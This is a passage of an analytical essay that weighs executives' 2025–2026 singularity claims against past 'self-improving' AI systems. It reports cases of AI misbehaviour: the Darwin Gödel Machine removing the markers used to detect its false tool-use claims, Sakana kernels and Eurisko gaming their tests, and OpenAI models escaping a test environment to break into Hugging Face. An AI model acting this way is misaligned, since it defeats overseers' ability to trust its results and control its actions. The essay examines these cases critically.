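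Investment did not fall with either of them. Gartner wrote in June 2024, in a report quoted by 404 Media, that AI investment "has reached a new high" although generative AI had mostly not delivered the business value that companies expected. It described investment as strong in August 2025 and again in October 2026. This is the clearest difference from the AI winters, when funders stopped paying for research. But continued spending is weak evidence that the technology will deliver, because, as van Lente's account would suggest, a company that has promised superintelligence and ordered the data centres for it cannot easily stop spending just because its customers have had a disappointing year.

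### Where Gartner placed AI in 2026

In 2026, Gartner placed different AI technologies at different points on its hype cycle. *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* puts AI agents at the peak of inflated expectations, where they had also been the year before. Gartner had already moved generative AI past the peak, and its talk *Understanding the Hype Cycle* has a section headed "Generative AI in the Trough". Hwang reported in the Korean outlet Digital Today that none of the 30 technologies on Gartner's 2026 chart for generative AI had reached the plateau.

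Yet most of today's agents run on the same language models as generative AI. If a company uses one model both to draft letters and to run an agent, that model is in the trough and at the peak at once. This makes the hype cycle very hard to refute, because when excitement about AI returns, an analyst can give it a new name and start another curve. Gartner also treats AGI as a separate technology. According to a summary by Spotlight AR, the 2025 chart put AGI more than ten years away and rated its maturity "embryonic".

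Gartner (2026) wrote that companies' concerns about generative AI had shifted from what the models can do to whether the applications are reliable and pay off financially. It found that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years. Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor control of risks. Both expectations could come true, since a company may cancel some projects and keep others. Cancellations would mostly show how hard it is to fit agents into ordinary businesses, though many people would probably take them as a sign that AI had failed again. An AI company could be using much better agents for its own research at the same time.

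## What have company leaders claimed since 2025, and what did they mean?

Between June 2025 and July 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind said that the singularity, or the self-improvement that might lead to it, had begun or was close. Most of them seem to have meant that AI had started to help people build better AI, and they rarely said what would prove them wrong. Some leaders also made predictions with dates, and most of those whose dates have passed were too early. In September 2026, several of the same people called for AI development to slow down.

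| Date | Speaker and place | Words | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, on his blog | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." | A mixture of all three ideas |
| July 30, 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, in an open letter | "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" | Good's self-improvement, at an early stage |
| January 2026 | Elon Musk of xAI, on the *Moonshots* podcast | "we have entered the technological singularity" | A point of no return |
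| May 19, 2026 | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, at Google's developer conference | "We're at the foothills of the singularity" | The years leading up to AGI |
| July 25, 2026 | Altman, on the *Relentless* podcast | "We are now, like, in the singularity." | Probably self-improvement, arriving gradually |

### Past the horizon or in the foothills

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman called the use of AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", which is Good's idea. He also described technological progress as "one smooth curve", as Kurzweil does. His "event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns, recalls Vinge's limit on prediction. But Altman can't have meant that the future had become impossible to foresee, because he went on to predict that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes.

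The claim about self-improvement is the easiest part to test. Altman wrote that progress would be very different if AI let researchers do ten years' work in one year, or even in a month. That would be at least a tenfold speed-up, far more than the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR later estimated in the growth of Anthropic's test scores. But he did not say when it would happen, or that its absence would count against his claim.

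His gradual version of the singularity is much harder to refute. In his account, each new wonder soon becomes routine, so daily life feels normal while the singularity is under way, but it would also feel normal if there were no singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, pointed out that people could treat every new capability as another sign that it had arrived. On the podcast in July 2026, Altman added, "This is the moment", which is hard to reconcile with his description in the essay of a singularity that happens "bit by bit".

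Zuckerberg's letter for Meta, *Personal Superintelligence*, calls the improvement in the company's AI systems "slow for now, but undeniable" and superintelligence "now in sight", but includes no measurements. Meta published no before-and-after tests that could have proved the first claim wrong. On an earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg gave the example of an agent built on Meta's Llama 4 model that was finding improvements to Facebook's recommendation algorithm. Such an agent may make Facebook better at choosing posts, but it does not make Llama better at designing its successor.

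Musk came closer to a definition. LaPresse (2026) reported that in January he described the singularity as "a point of no return", at which AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. He did not say what people could no longer undo, so we can't test whether we have passed that point. At the end of the month, he called Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another, "just the very early stages of the singularity", according to Fortune (2026). The agents' messages are weak evidence for any of the three ideas, because they don't show that the agents are improving AI or that people have lost the ability to switch them off.

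In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026), Hassabis said that the company had debated the line, and that to him the singularity "means the era that we're in". That definition makes the claim impossible to disprove, but he has also made claims that could turn out false. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he expected AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029, and described progress so far as "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers more productive. In June he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that people would recognise the foothills in ten years' time, a claim that will be hard to defend if there is still no AGI in 2036.

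### Four replies

Musk and Hassabis had each explained what they meant, so Marcus's complaint that the leaders never defined the term is not quite right. But an outsider can't tell from either explanation what to look for, and that is the more important part of his complaint. Marcus traced Musk's talk of the singularity back to 2017 and accused Altman of copying Musk. He considered Hassabis's "foothills" a safer claim.

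Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, reject the comparison between human and machine intelligence. Quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, they argue that there is "no single ladder" that people and machines are climbing, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This objection works well against the claim that AI is about to overtake people in general, but less well against Good's argument, which requires a machine that is very good at AI research and perhaps at little else.

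They also object that a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, do not change while people use it. Nick Bostrom similarly compares working with AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". But a model that never changes can still help to improve AI. It can write code for the company that trains its successor, produce training examples and run experiments on new training methods. If the successor does this work better for the next model, the process meets the broader definition of recursive self-improvement, even though no single model improves itself. Fixed weights do slow the process, because lessons from daily use reach the next model only if the company collects them and trains on them.

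The two professors were responding partly to an incident a few days before Altman's podcast appeared. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models had escaped from a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Riemer and Peter called this a serious failure of OpenAI's security, and thought people mistook it for an awakening because the systems talk like us. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them. His first condition is stricter than Good's, because an intelligence explosion could begin with machines that improve AI only because their owners asked them to. The break-in showed that the models could get past the company's barriers, but he is right that it was not evidence of self-improvement.

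Bostrom thinks we might cross into the singularity without noticing. Someone who falls into a large black hole feels nothing unusual on crossing the event horizon. If this is a good comparison, the fact that life seems normal is not evidence for or against Altman's and Musk's claims, because life would seem normal on either side of the horizon.

A traveller who doesn't notice crossing a black hole's horizon can still work out where it is from the hole's mass. If the hole isn't spinning, the horizon is about three kilometres from the centre for every solar mass. The corresponding test for AI is Yudkowsky's test of whether each improvement triggers more than one other, and none of the leaders gave a figure for this. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement.

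### The chip seller who announced AGI and dismissed the singularity

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training advanced AI. He has called talk of the singularity "made up", and Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* reports his view that no researcher is anywhere near creating an all-powerful machine. In July 2026 he told Axios (2026) that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", and urged governments not to regulate because of dangers that had not appeared. The lack of a disaster so far is some evidence that today's models won't cause one, but much weaker evidence that more capable models won't.

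Yet Huang announced on September 6, 2026 that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's new model, Astra. Fortune counted this as his third such announcement (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he did not mention that test in September, and nobody had shown that Astra could pass it. His positions are consistent, since a machine could start a successful company without setting off an intelligence explosion. Both suit a company that wants customers to be impressed by AI and governments to leave it alone.

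Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, proposed to Roytburg a test based on interest rates rather than executives' statements. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should add about one point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Growth on the scale Altman and Amodei describe would mean real rates near 10%. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021. Halperin attributes part of this rise to spending on data centres but sees no sign of a singularity in it.

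He also cited research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point, on average, around major model releases. Halperin thought this suggested that investors were disappointed. They could also have been frightened, because nervous investors buy government bonds, which pushes yields down. Bond prices reflect what investors believe, and investors may be as slow to notice a change in AI as anyone else.

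### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential" to "the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (by September 2025 at the latest) and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (by March 2026). He added that programmers would still have to decide what the software should do.

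Amodei did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all the code in the world, he was wrong, because even Google, which builds its own AI models, reported in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code. If he meant Anthropic's code, it is less clear whether he was wrong. In October 2025 he said the prediction had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. But Anthropic later reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code accepted into its shared codebase in May 2026. If the share had reached 90% across the company seven months earlier, Anthropic would probably have reported a higher number. Perhaps Amodei was counting only certain teams, or including code that never reached the shared codebase.

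Amodei's prediction was therefore too early, but not absurd. Anthropic says Claude's share of its merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025. Google's share rose by about 50 percentage points in 18 months, from a little over 25% in October 2024 to about 75%. At that rate it would reach 90% in about October 2026, roughly a year after Amodei's first deadline. A prediction in March 2025 that AI would write a fifth of Anthropic's code a year later would have been much less accurate.

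The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up the work. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a week. If AI takes over 80 of those lines, its share is 80%, and the company gets the same software with less human work. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and AI adds 400, its share is also 80%, but the company gets five times as much code, some of which it may not need.

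Even in the first case, the gain may be small, because engineers spend much of their time on other things. Suppose that writing code takes up 30% of an engineer's week and AI does 80% of that writing. This saves 24% of the week, so the engineer works 1/0.76, or about 1.3, times as fast. If checking the AI's code then takes 10% of the week, the speed-up falls to 1/0.86, or about 1.16. (AI could also help with the checking, of course, or make experiments possible that nobody would otherwise have had time to program.)

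Checking AI-written code seems to take real work. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers must go through the AI's code line by line because it too often invents something that does not work. A researcher quoted in the article did not consider this use of AI genuine recursive self-improvement, since people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. The percentage of lines written by AI would be the same whether AI had chosen the research project or had only written the code for an engineer's idea.

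### Musk's dates, and Altman's

Musk has repeatedly predicted AI that is smarter than people, each time with a new date. In 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In 2024 he predicted AGI, which he described as AI smarter than the smartest human, by the end of 2025. According to Electrek (2026), he moved the date to 2026 after 2025 passed without AGI. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that AI could surpass human intelligence that year (Umeh, 2026, *Musk forecasts AI-driven economic boom, predicts machines may outthink humans by 2026*).

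The first two predictions failed. By the end of 2025 AI was better than most people at many written tasks, but no system could match the best human at everything. The deadline for the third has not passed, and because it says only "could", it would not be false even if the deadline were missed. In December 2024 Musk also put the probability that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. If he is wrong, his Brier score for that forecast will be about 1, the worst possible.

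One of Altman's dated predictions has done better. He wrote in his 2025 essay that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". Axios reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was telling officials in Washington that Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. If even a few of those results hold up, he was right on a reasonable reading, though "novel insights" is a low bar. He also wrote that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. Factory robots have done that for decades, so he presumably meant something more general, but anyone judging the prediction would have to guess what.

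Altman expects AI to exceed human intelligence across the board by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*. In July 2026, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave an 11% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year. The bet was on an announcement, so it could pay out even without agreement that AGI existed.

### What the leaders had to gain

Most of these statements came at commercially useful moments. Musk declared that the singularity had begun just as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. Zuckerberg's letter appeared a few hours before Meta reported its quarterly results, according to Windows Central's *Zuckerberg's latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you*. Meta told investors it planned to spend $66 billion to $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that infrastructure and pay for technical staff would raise its costs in 2026, according to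 AdNews' *Mark Zuckerberg reports ‘glimpses’ of AI systems improving themselves* (2025). Executives who have to justify such spending have an obvious reason to say that superintelligence is in sight.

The companies were also competing for researchers. Fortune (2025) reported that, in the month of his essay, Altman said Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million to lure staff away. People who believe they are close to the most important invention in history may turn down even that much money to stay. By the summer of 2026, pursuing self-improving AI had become a way to raise money. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to do so, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving to found a company that aims to automate AI research. Critics of METR's report pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

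Hassabis gave a different motive, telling Axios that he had used "a little bit provocative" terms because he wanted governments and economists to prepare for AGI more urgently. He may well have been sincere, but terms chosen to provoke people are not a careful estimate of how close AGI is.

### The calls to slow down

In his September 12, 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate. He committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit them too, and Musk posted, "Dario is right". Zuckerberg disagreed and suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

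Salesmanship doesn't explain this well, because a company that only wanted to impress customers and investors would have little reason to ask for a delay to its next product. Huang had offered a more elaborate commercial explanation two days earlier at a Goldman Sachs conference, claiming that companies were talking about cybersecurity because they were about to launch products for it. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes him asking, "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" That could explain some of the warnings about hacking, but not why companies that make their money from better models would want to build them more slowly.

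In his July interview, Huang had made a stronger argument, that some companies hope for regulations that will give them an advantage. If everyone slows down, the companies in front may stay there. Amodei and Altman, whose companies were in front, asked for a slowdown, while Zuckerberg, whose company was behind, did not want one. Musk's support for a slowdown fits the argument less well, since xAI's models also trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He might have wanted time to catch up, but then being behind could explain both his support and Zuckerberg's opposition, so neither is much evidence for Huang's argument.

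At least some of the leaders were probably worried as well as self-interested. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported that Anthropic had already given up some sales in April by holding back its Mythos model because people might use it for hacking, though it made an equally powerful model available to some customers in June. But sincere people can still get the date wrong, as Amodei probably did with his prediction about code. In his September essay, he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He could have meant the soft kind that Hassabis described, with engineers working faster, or the beginning of the runaway process that Good imagined.

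## Why is news of self-improving systems read as proof that the singularity is near?

Since the early 1980s, researchers and companies have repeatedly announced self-improving AI systems, and each time some people have seen the start of Good's intelligence explosion. Most of these systems achieved something real, but when people checked, they usually found that the system had improved one narrow thing, with more human help than the headlines suggested. Similar reports would appear whether or not an intelligence explosion was close, so most of them are weak evidence that it is.

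### Eurisko, the war-game champion

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, finished a program called AM that explored mathematics. It began with 115 concepts about sets and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for building new concepts out of old ones, and it reached arithmetic and prime numbers. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had seemed to bring "the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep". But according to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the share of AM's new concepts that were any good later fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and it began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even.

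Lenat thought AM lacked suitable rules for numbers, because he had written its rules for sets. His next program, Eurisko, could apply its rules to the rules themselves. If a rule had often worked, for example, Eurisko might try a more general version of it. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for Traveller, a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules, and won the American championship. Most rivals entered about 20 large ships, while Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Eurisko won again in 1982 under new rules, and the organisers said they would end the tournament if it won a third time.

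Johnson's article explains how much the program depended on Lenat, although its title suggests the program had a mind of its own. According to *EURISKO*, Lenat typed in 146 concepts for the game, and every morning he read the night's results, deleted the rules he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He credited about 60% of the victory to himself and 40% to Eurisko. He also admitted that the program had mostly found loopholes in the game. A hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next power of ten below its size, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99. The first hit then left 100, enough for the ship to fight on as before.

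Eurisko improved itself a little. It sometimes replaced a function in its own code with a faster one that did nearly the same job, though most of these replacements introduced bugs. Lenat also wanted it to rewrite the code that controlled its search, but he reported that this "has always resulted in bugs". One new rule earned a nearly perfect score for usefulness, and he was excited until he found that it only added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. He had to stop the program from changing some of its code. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown conceded that getting a program to learn new heuristics had been much harder than they expected.

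For decades outsiders couldn't check how much of the success was Eurisko's own. White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that Lenat kept Eurisko's code private, that the published papers avoided technical details, and that the code later turned up in public archives. From what Lenat wrote, Eurisko learned mostly from its own play, while the rules of Traveller determined who won and a person threw out the bad lessons.

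### Facebook's bots and Google's AutoML

In 2017 researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. The training rewarded good deals but not good English, so the bots drifted into a shorthand. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) translates one line, "i i can i i i everything else", as an offer to take three items and leave the rest.

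Facebook's researchers had only changed the bots' set-up, because they wanted bots that could bargain with people, but newspapers reported that the company had shut the bots down in alarm. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected some of the coverage, including an Australian television channel that called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency". Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* reported that Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity". Netimperative quotes him as saying that if changing an experiment counts as shutting down AI, every researcher does it whenever they stop a program. The Hindu had printed the false story from a news agency, and later used it in a column as an example of how such mistakes happen.

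These bots also learned from their own play. What they learned could make them better at dividing up hats, but it wouldn't help anyone build a better bot.

Google's AutoML, announced in May 2017, was closer to what Good had in mind, because it designed AI. One neural network proposed designs for others, and their test scores guided its next proposals. By the end of the year, news outlets ran headlines saying that Google's AI had created a "child" that outperformed anything people had made. The child, NASNet, correctly identified 82.7% of the pictures in a standard test, 1.2 percentage points better than the best published result.

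Google's engineers had chosen the building blocks that AutoML used to design neural networks and the test that ranked the designs. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar of Carnegie Mellon University found that picking designs at random from similar building blocks did about as well as the leading automated methods, so much of the credit belonged to the people who had chosen the blocks. AutoML improved one part of AI development, but the networks it designed did not make it better at designing networks.

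### What AlphaGo Zero did not settle

In October 2017 Google DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself and passed the best human players within three days. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took this as evidence in his long-running argument with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", a takeoff so sudden that one AI project overtakes the rest of the world.

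Hanson had argued that AI would advance through a mass of accumulated knowledge and specialised parts built by many companies, so no single project would get far ahead. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero used none of the centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it. Computer Go had also gone from hopeless against professionals to far better than them in about two years, without any program redesigning itself. He granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress, so his own theory had not predicted it.

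Hanson replied that computer scientists had long used simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. In his experience, software for a wide range of work needs complicated combinations of many tools. He thought the complexity of the broadest systems would be better evidence than the simplicity of a narrow one.

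I think Hanson was right about how little this one program could show, because both theories allow for fast progress at a board game.

Language models have since provided a broader test. One fairly simple design, trained with more data and computing power, can translate, write code and solve mathematical problems, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But these models learned from a vast amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. DeepMind's lead in Go was also short, since Facebook released a comparable program and its code about seven months later.

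AlphaGo Zero's three days of training are less surprising given how much computing they required. DeepMind reported that it played 4.9 million practice games in that time, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is 392 million seconds, or more than twelve years of play on one machine. Finishing in three days would have taken about 1,500 machines playing at once. Like Eurisko, AlphaGo Zero learned from its own play, judged against a fixed standard, and getting better at Go did not make it better at designing Go programs.

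### Three systems from 2025

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to rewrite kernels, the small programs that run basic operations on Nvidia's chips. The system was an attempt to improve one part of AI development, and Sakana said it made common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Because the company had published its code, outsiders could rerun it, and within days they found that one kernel with a claimed 150-fold speed-up was about three times slower than the original. A flaw in the test had let kernels pass without doing the work, by reading the correct answer that an earlier calculation had left in memory. Sakana acknowledged the flaw and revised its claims.

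Three months later, Sakana and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia presented an agent that edits its own code. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* traces the name to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the new system tries changes on programming tests and keeps an archive of working versions. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. On another test, Polyglot, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

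The language model inside the agent stayed the same throughout. The gains came from better tools around it, such as those for editing files or comparing several attempted solutions. The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so that improved agents could not use their new skills to make further improvements. That version reached 39% on SWE-bench. About 11 of the 30 points gained therefore depended on the recursive part, which suggests a real but modest feedback loop. The system also cheated, as Lenat's rule had. When the researchers asked it to stop falsely claiming that it had used its tools, one version removed the markers they were using to detect the false claims.

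Clune told Der Spiegel in 2026 that self-improving AI was where image generation had been a decade earlier, and that every obstacle already had a solution that only needed refining. The comparison may be too hopeful, because people can see at a glance whether a picture looks right but can't judge a new research direction that quickly.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from May 2025, had effects outside the laboratory. Its language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions go into the next round. Google said AlphaEvolve had recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity through better scheduling and made one kernel used to train its Gemini models 23% faster. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it was speeding up part of the training for later versions of the models it depends on.

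The faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so a run of 100 days would finish a day early. The kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, which limited the saving. If getting a new model 1% sooner brings the next such discovery about 1% sooner, the feedback loop speeds up progress very little. People also chose the problems and wrote the tests, so this was another case of AI improving one part of AI development.

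AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a famous method from 1969. Mathematicians pointed out that a 1970 method needs only 46, but that method can't be nested to multiply larger matrices, and nesting is what made the 1969 method important. The new method was a small but real advance that anyone could check with algebra, whereas outsiders can't check the savings Google reports in its data centres.

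### A model that helped to create itself, and a network of bots

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it called the model "instrumental in creating itself", which some headlines shortened to a model that had built itself. OpenAI's team directed the work, using early versions of the model to help find bugs in the training, manage the release and interpret test results. Programmers have used earlier versions of their tools to make later ones since the 1960s, when they began writing compilers (programs that translate code for the machine) in the language being compiled. OpenAI did not estimate how much longer the work would have taken without the model. In its safety report on the release, the company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached its "High" level for self-improvement, roughly the equivalent of giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

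The agents on Moltbook, the social network that Musk called an early stage of the singularity, ran on language models that had already been trained and learned nothing from what they posted, so they were not improving. People were most alarmed that some agents seemed to want private channels where humans could not read their messages. According to Kahn, a researcher traced the three most widely shared screenshots and found that two came from human accounts marketing messaging apps for AI, while the third showed a post that did not exist. Users may have told their bots what to write in other posts.

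Agents might well write such posts without a human prompt, because they learned from science fiction and from online forums where people often ask to talk in private. Their training data probably also included articles about Facebook's bots, so Batra called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". Moltbook did pose real but more ordinary dangers. The security firm Wiz found an open database containing 1.5 million access keys and 35,000 email addresses. Kahn adds that a bot that merely imitates a plot could still do damage, because the agents could act on their users' computers.

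Some people took the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 for an awakening, while others saw a security failure. The two Sydney professors quoted in The Week blamed the first interpretation on "anthropomorphic seduction".

### One word for several processes

People have called nearly all of these systems self-improving, or treated them as steps towards self-improvement, but very different things improved:

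| System | What improved | What people supplied or kept fixed | Closest meaning of "self-improving" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | War-game fleets and some of its own rules | Starting concepts, daily weeding, search control | Learning from its own play |
| Facebook's bots | Bargaining | Items and rewards | Learning from its own play |
| AutoML | Designs for image recognition | Building blocks and tests | Improving part of AI development |
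| AlphaGo Zero | Go | Rules and learning method | Learning from its own play |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Some kernels, by less than claimed | Language models and a flawed test | Improving part of AI development |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tools around a language model | The model and the tests | Improving part of AI development |
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms, including one for training Gemini | Problems and tests | Improving part of AI development |
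| GPT-5.3-Codex | Engineers' work, by an unstated amount | Goals and decisions | Improving part of AI development |
| Moltbook's agents | Nothing | The models | None |

None of these systems led a research programme or built its successor alone. But a reader who knows Good's argument may see "self-improving" and assume the rest of the argument applies. Researchers sometimes have good reasons for using the term broadly. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies "recursive self-improvement" to everything from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing most of it, because it studies how the first might lead to the second. The paper states this definition openly, but a headline has no room for it.

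### Names that assume the result

Drew McDermott, then a young AI researcher at MIT, complained about a related habit in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). Programmers, he wrote, gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND, and so assumed what they were supposed to demonstrate. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested calling the procedure G0034 instead, and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 understood something. He thought that a well-known program, the General Problem Solver, had caused needless excitement, and proposed renaming it the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

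AM's discovery of numbers was more limited than its name suggests. As Haase explains, the program found a way to replace every item in a list with the same symbol, T, so that any two lists of equal length became identical. Lenat named these rows of Ts "Numbers", supplying a connection to the idea of number that the program did not have. The rule that made the rows could not work on its own results, so it was useful only once. Someone who had heard only that AM had discovered numbers would have had no reason to expect it to get stuck.

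"Darwin Gödel Machine" is also a wishful name, because it recalls a machine that proves each change is an improvement, and the real system does not use proofs. Under McDermott's rule, we might call it a program that edits a coding agent and keeps the versions that pass more tests. Such a program is still interesting, but this description sounds less like the start of an intelligence explosion.

### Press releases without baselines

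A baseline shows what would have happened without the supposed improvement. The baseline for AutoML was random search, and for the Darwin Gödel Machine it was the version without recursion. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it would have been a similar team working without the model. Announcements often leave the baseline out, and reporters on a deadline can't easily work it out.

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, told The Register in 2017 that the large company laboratories deserved some of the blame for hype because they published articles about their own work that looked like journalism but made little effort to be objective. The Facebook story is a partial exception, because the researchers had described a modest experiment and the newspapers added the alarm. A company that gains from sounding impressive can exaggerate a story, and newspapers that gain from sounding alarming can then exaggerate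 it further.

### How much a report should change your mind

People's existing beliefs also affect how they read these reports. Batra told Kahn that the reactions to his bots and to Moltbook revealed more about people than about the machines: "We want to read the tea leaves, we want to see meaning". Bayes' rule shows how much a report should change someone's beliefs. The numbers below are illustrative.

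Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that takeoff is near, and a company announces that its model helped to build the next one. If takeoff is near, such an announcement is very likely, say 90%. But useful tools and eager marketing departments would make it likely anyway, say 70%. Your new estimate should be

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.09 / 0.72 = 12.5%.

Now suppose the report is that a system has improved its own training method over several generations without help, and that outsiders have confirmed it. You might give this a 60% chance of appearing if takeoff is near and 10% if it isn't. Your estimate should then rise to

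(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%.

The second report was less likely than the first even if takeoff is near, but it is much stronger evidence because it would be so surprising if takeoff were not near. People who take the company's announcement as proof usually ask only whether it fits their theory, but they also need to ask how well it fits the alternative.

Someone who was 50% confident that the singularity is near would become only about 56% confident after hearing the weak report. They may feel that the news has confirmed a strong belief, even though they were nearly as confident before hearing it.

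Weak reports can add up, but they are seldom independent of each other. Ten independent reports like the company's announcement would raise a probability of 10% to about 58%. Ten articles about one press release, however, count as one report, and rival companies may make similar claims because they are competing for the same investors.

### The opposite mistake

The inflated claims about Eurisko, Facebook's bots and the AI CUDA Engineer are a good reason to check the next report of a self-improving system, but not to dismiss it, because they aren't evidence of what the next system does. Someone who learned from AutoML to ignore news of AI designing AI might also have ignored AlphaEvolve, or Anthropic's later report that Claude writes most of the company's code.

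Extending the same example shows why checking helps. Suppose the strong result has a 60% chance of existing if takeoff is near and 10% if not, and always makes headlines when it exists. Suppose also that when it doesn't exist, there is still a 50% chance that someone publishes the same headline. The headline then has an 80% chance of appearing if takeoff is near and 55% if not, so seeing it should raise your estimate that takeoff is near from 10% to only about 14%. If you check and the result is real, your estimate should rise to 40%. If the result doesn't exist, your estimate should fall to about 5%. Someone who dismisses the headline without checking it stays at 10% in both cases.

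### What an informative report would contain

The most useful reports specify exactly what improved, what stayed fixed and what people did. Lenat's account of Eurisko is still a good model, since he counted the concepts he had typed in and estimated his own share of the credit. But he did not let others run the program. Letting others run a system can quickly expose a false result, as happened with the AI CUDA Engineer.

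A report should also compare the system with a simpler method given the same amount of computing, as tests of random search did for AutoML. The system shouldn't be able to alter or exploit the test, and some of the problems should be new to it. Otherwise a high score may mean only that the system found a loophole, as Eurisko did to win at Traveller.

A report of an intelligence explosion should also give the gains from each generation separately. Suppose a system improves itself four times, with computers and human help held constant. If these rounds speed up the next generation's research by 10%, 12%, 15% and 19%, each improvement is helping to produce a larger one. Speedups of 10%, 6%, 3% and 1% would mean the gains are shrinking towards zero, as they did with AM.

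## How fast is AI improving, by the measures forecasters use?

AI has improved faster since 2024 than before, according to the two measures forecasters use most. The length of the software tasks that the best models can complete has doubled about every four months, and their scores on a combined index of tests have risen by about 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate. The public scores do not clearly show a further acceleration in 2026. Models do much worse on companies' real work than on the tests, and economic growth has stayed ordinary.

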